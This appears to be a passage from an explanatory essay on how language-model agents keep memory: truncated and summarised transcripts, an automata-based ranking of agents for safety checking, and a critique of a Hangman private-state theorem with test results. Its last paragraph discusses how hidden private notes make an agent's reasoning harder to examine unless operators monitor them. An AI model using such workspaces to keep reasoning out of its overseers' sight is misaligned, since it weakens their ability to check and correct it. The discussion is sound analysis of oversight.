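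The path and the landmarks were also in place before the agent arrived, so only the fading trail recorded what the agent had done. An agent with 256 weights and a trail outscored one with 400 weights and no marks, which meets the researchers' test for externalised memory. But agents on the unmarked grid happened to do worse with 400 weights than with 256, so the agent with the trail had a lower score to beat. An agent with 576 weights and no marks did slightly better than the one with 256 weights and a trail.

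### The transcript of a language model

Language-model agents keep most of their memory outside the model. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. As Waites (2026) explains in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, the software that calls the model stores the conversation and sends all of it back with every new message. This software therefore stores the state that registers would store in a circuit.

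The transcript contains the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of any tools it used. It usually lacks the reasoning behind earlier replies, which standard chat systems discard after each turn. It also has a maximum length, which Waites put in March 2026 at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for typical models and perhaps a million for the largest. Thirty academic papers of about 10,000 tokens each would exceed the lower figure.

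When the transcript gets too long, the software has to shorten it, most simply by keeping only the most recent exchanges. This turns the transcript into a delay line like those in Kleene's loop-free nets, and in a long enough corridor the record of the sign is dropped first.

Another method is to replace the transcript with a summary written by a language model. The software produces each new summary from the old one and the new messages, so the summary works like the state of a finite machine. In the corridor, a one-word summary would be enough, but the model has to predict that the sign will matter later. Waites gives the example of someone who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. After several rounds of summarising, the chatbot may have lost the fact that should stop it from offering betting tips.

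Knowing the future task helps most when memory is limited. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) compared a general rule for what to store with one based on exact knowledge of how the agent would be used. The informed rule retained more of the useful information, and its advantage was larger with memory budgets of 100 and 200 than with a budget of 500. The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests why, since which pasts a machine can safely merge depends on what it will have to do afterwards. A partial remedy is to "pin" important documents, so the software copies them word for word into each shortened transcript.

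A model may not be able to detect that its transcript has changed. Waites set up an agent so that a second program would summarise its transcript after a single message, reducing it from 3,404 tokens to 541. When Waites asked whether this had happened, the agent said no. It could describe the summary in its input, but said it was a briefing from the start of the conversation. Once the software included a count of past summaries with each message, the agent answered correctly. The count serves much the same purpose as the reliable clock in Orseau and Ring's model, and the agent likewise has to rely on whoever supplies it.

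In the multi-agent tests of *PiSAs* (2026), an agent with private memory condenses everything it has seen into a structured note that only it can read, and this note replaces the raw material in its input. Agents with shared memory instead write to a common store, and every agent's input includes the store's contents alongside the raw material.

### Ranking agents by their memory

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Just Automata?*, sort language-model agents by the kind of memory they have, using the Chomsky hierarchy, a standard ranking of abstract machines by what they can compute:

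- An agent with a fixed, finite set of states is equivalent to a finite automaton. Their examples include rule-based chatbots.
- An agent that also has a stack, from which it can remove only the most recently added item, is equivalent to a pushdown automaton. Their examples are systems in which a manager splits a task into nested subtasks.
- An agent that can freely read and write unlimited memory is equivalent to a Turing machine. Their examples are agents such as Auto-GPT that reason in a loop and keep a scratchpad.

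The practical aim is to use the weakest kind of agent that can do the job. A program can check whether a finite automaton will ever reach an unsafe state, if it does not have too many states, but no program can do this for every Turing machine.

Koohestani and colleagues define each class of agent with the same components as the corresponding automaton, so their proofs, which match the components one by one, add little. Deciding which definition an actual system satisfies is harder. They acknowledge that a model's context window is a form of memory, so an agent built as a fixed flowchart counts as a finite automaton only if the software strictly limits what the model sees.

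The ranking also depends on where the agent's boundary lies. A Turing machine consists of a finite-state controller and a tape. If the tape belongs to the environment, the agent is only the controller, a finite-state machine. Koohestani and colleagues themselves rely on this fact when they observe that several finite-state agents sharing unlimited memory can together do whatever a Turing machine can.

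Actual scratchpads are also finite. A context window that holds 200,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can have about 10^1,000,000 different contents. An agent whose only memory is its window is therefore technically a finite automaton, but it has far too many states for anyone to check one by one. For safety checks, the number of states an agent can reach matters more than its place in the hierarchy.

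### A host without a word

In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses letters. After each guess, the host shows where, if anywhere, the letter appears. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that a language model with only the public transcript cannot properly host the game, because it has nowhere to keep the word.

They define a "private state interactive task" as one in which the agent privately chooses a secret s at the start and then gives the reply R(s, H, x) to each message x, where H is the public transcript so far and R is a fixed rule. Their theorem states that no agent whose replies depend only on H and x can guarantee both of the following:

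- Consistency: for some fixed secret s, every reply equals R(s, H, x).
- Secrecy: until the rules of the task reveal the secret, the transcript is compatible with at least one other secret.

For the proof, suppose two words both fit the transcript but call for different replies to the next guess. The agent sees the same transcript whichever word is the true one, so its reply has the same probabilities in both cases, and it cannot be certain to reply correctly in both.

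This seems to contradict Alexander's theorem that an agent without private memory can produce every history with the same probability as an agent that has it. A host who draws a word at random and remembers it has private memory, so the theorem implies that some host without a stored word can play so that no player could tell the two apart. Such a host can, after each guess, draw a word at random from all those that fit the transcript, answer as if it were the secret word, and then forget it.

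Suppose the possible words are "cat", "car", "cot" and "dog", all equally likely. The player guesses A. The forgetful host happens to draw "car", shows an A in second place and forgets the word. The player guesses T. The host now draws from "cat" and "car", happens to get "cat", and shows a T in third place. The chance of these two replies is ½ × ½ = ¼, exactly the chance that a host with a stored word would have chosen "cat". Every reply fits a single word, although the host had another word in mind one move earlier. (A host who draws a word is also a weighted mixture of hosts with one fixed word each, a case that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) had already covered.)

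The forgetful host satisfies both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues state them, so it is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Their proof relies on a stronger requirement, that the replies match the particular word chosen at the start. With that requirement, the theorem is correct but follows almost immediately, because an agent that sees only the transcript cannot know the result of a random choice that left no trace there.

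A single game cannot show whether a host meets the stronger requirement, so Baldelli and colleagues test it by copying the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they ask the host to reveal its secret word. In each of five others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word. All five words fit the transcript, and one is the word the host revealed. The host passes if it says yes to that word and no to the other four.

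A host that has stored its word uses the same word in every copy, but a forgetful host draws a new word in each. If only the five candidates remain and they are equally likely, the forgetful host says yes to the revealed word with probability 1/5 and no to each of the others with probability 4/5, so it passes with probability (1/5) × (4/5)⁴, or about 8 per cent. This doesn't contradict Alexander's theorem, which concerns the probability of each single history and excludes environments that can run copies of the agent.

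Even this test does not always require private memory. A host with the same word wired in for every game passes without memory. If its designer wants the word to vary, the host can compute it from the player's opening message using a secret formula. Every copy of the transcript contains that message, so the host gets the same word each time, and a player who doesn't know the formula cannot work it out. The host needs private memory when it must choose at random during the game, its answers must agree across copies, and nothing in the transcript reveals the choice, even to someone who knows the host's design.

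Baldelli and colleagues ran the test on four open language models, with 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of agent. In their other task, the agent plays a patient with a hidden illness. The table shows the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models, in per cent.

| Agent | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| public transcript only | 2–12 | 2–26 |
| four systems that retrieve stored facts | 0–14 | 0–50 |
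| keeps all its private reasoning | 82–98 | 16–82 |
| decides for itself when to rewrite a private note | 12–78 | 14–50 |
| has to rewrite a private note every turn | 76–100 | 18–96 |

The models without private memory did about as well at Hangman as the forgetful host would. The test compares answers from separate copies, so their low scores do not show that they contradicted themselves within a game. A language model might also contradict itself within a game, since it would have to find the words that fit the transcript and choose among them with the right probabilities. A short program with a dictionary can do this easily, but Alexander names the computation such tasks require as one of the theorem's limits.

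The private notes were usually shorter than 100 tokens, while the agents that kept all their reasoning needed about ten times as much space. Even with a note, one of the models often revealed the illness it was supposed to hide, which counted as a failure.

The player cannot see these notes, but the software that runs the agent can, because it inserts them into the model's input at every turn. Baldelli and colleagues warn that a hidden workspace makes an agent's reasoning harder to examine unless someone monitors the workspace. The operator can monitor it because the notes are ordinary text in the operator's system. For the same reason, the operator's software could rewrite the notes between turns, as the environment does in Orseau and Ring's model.
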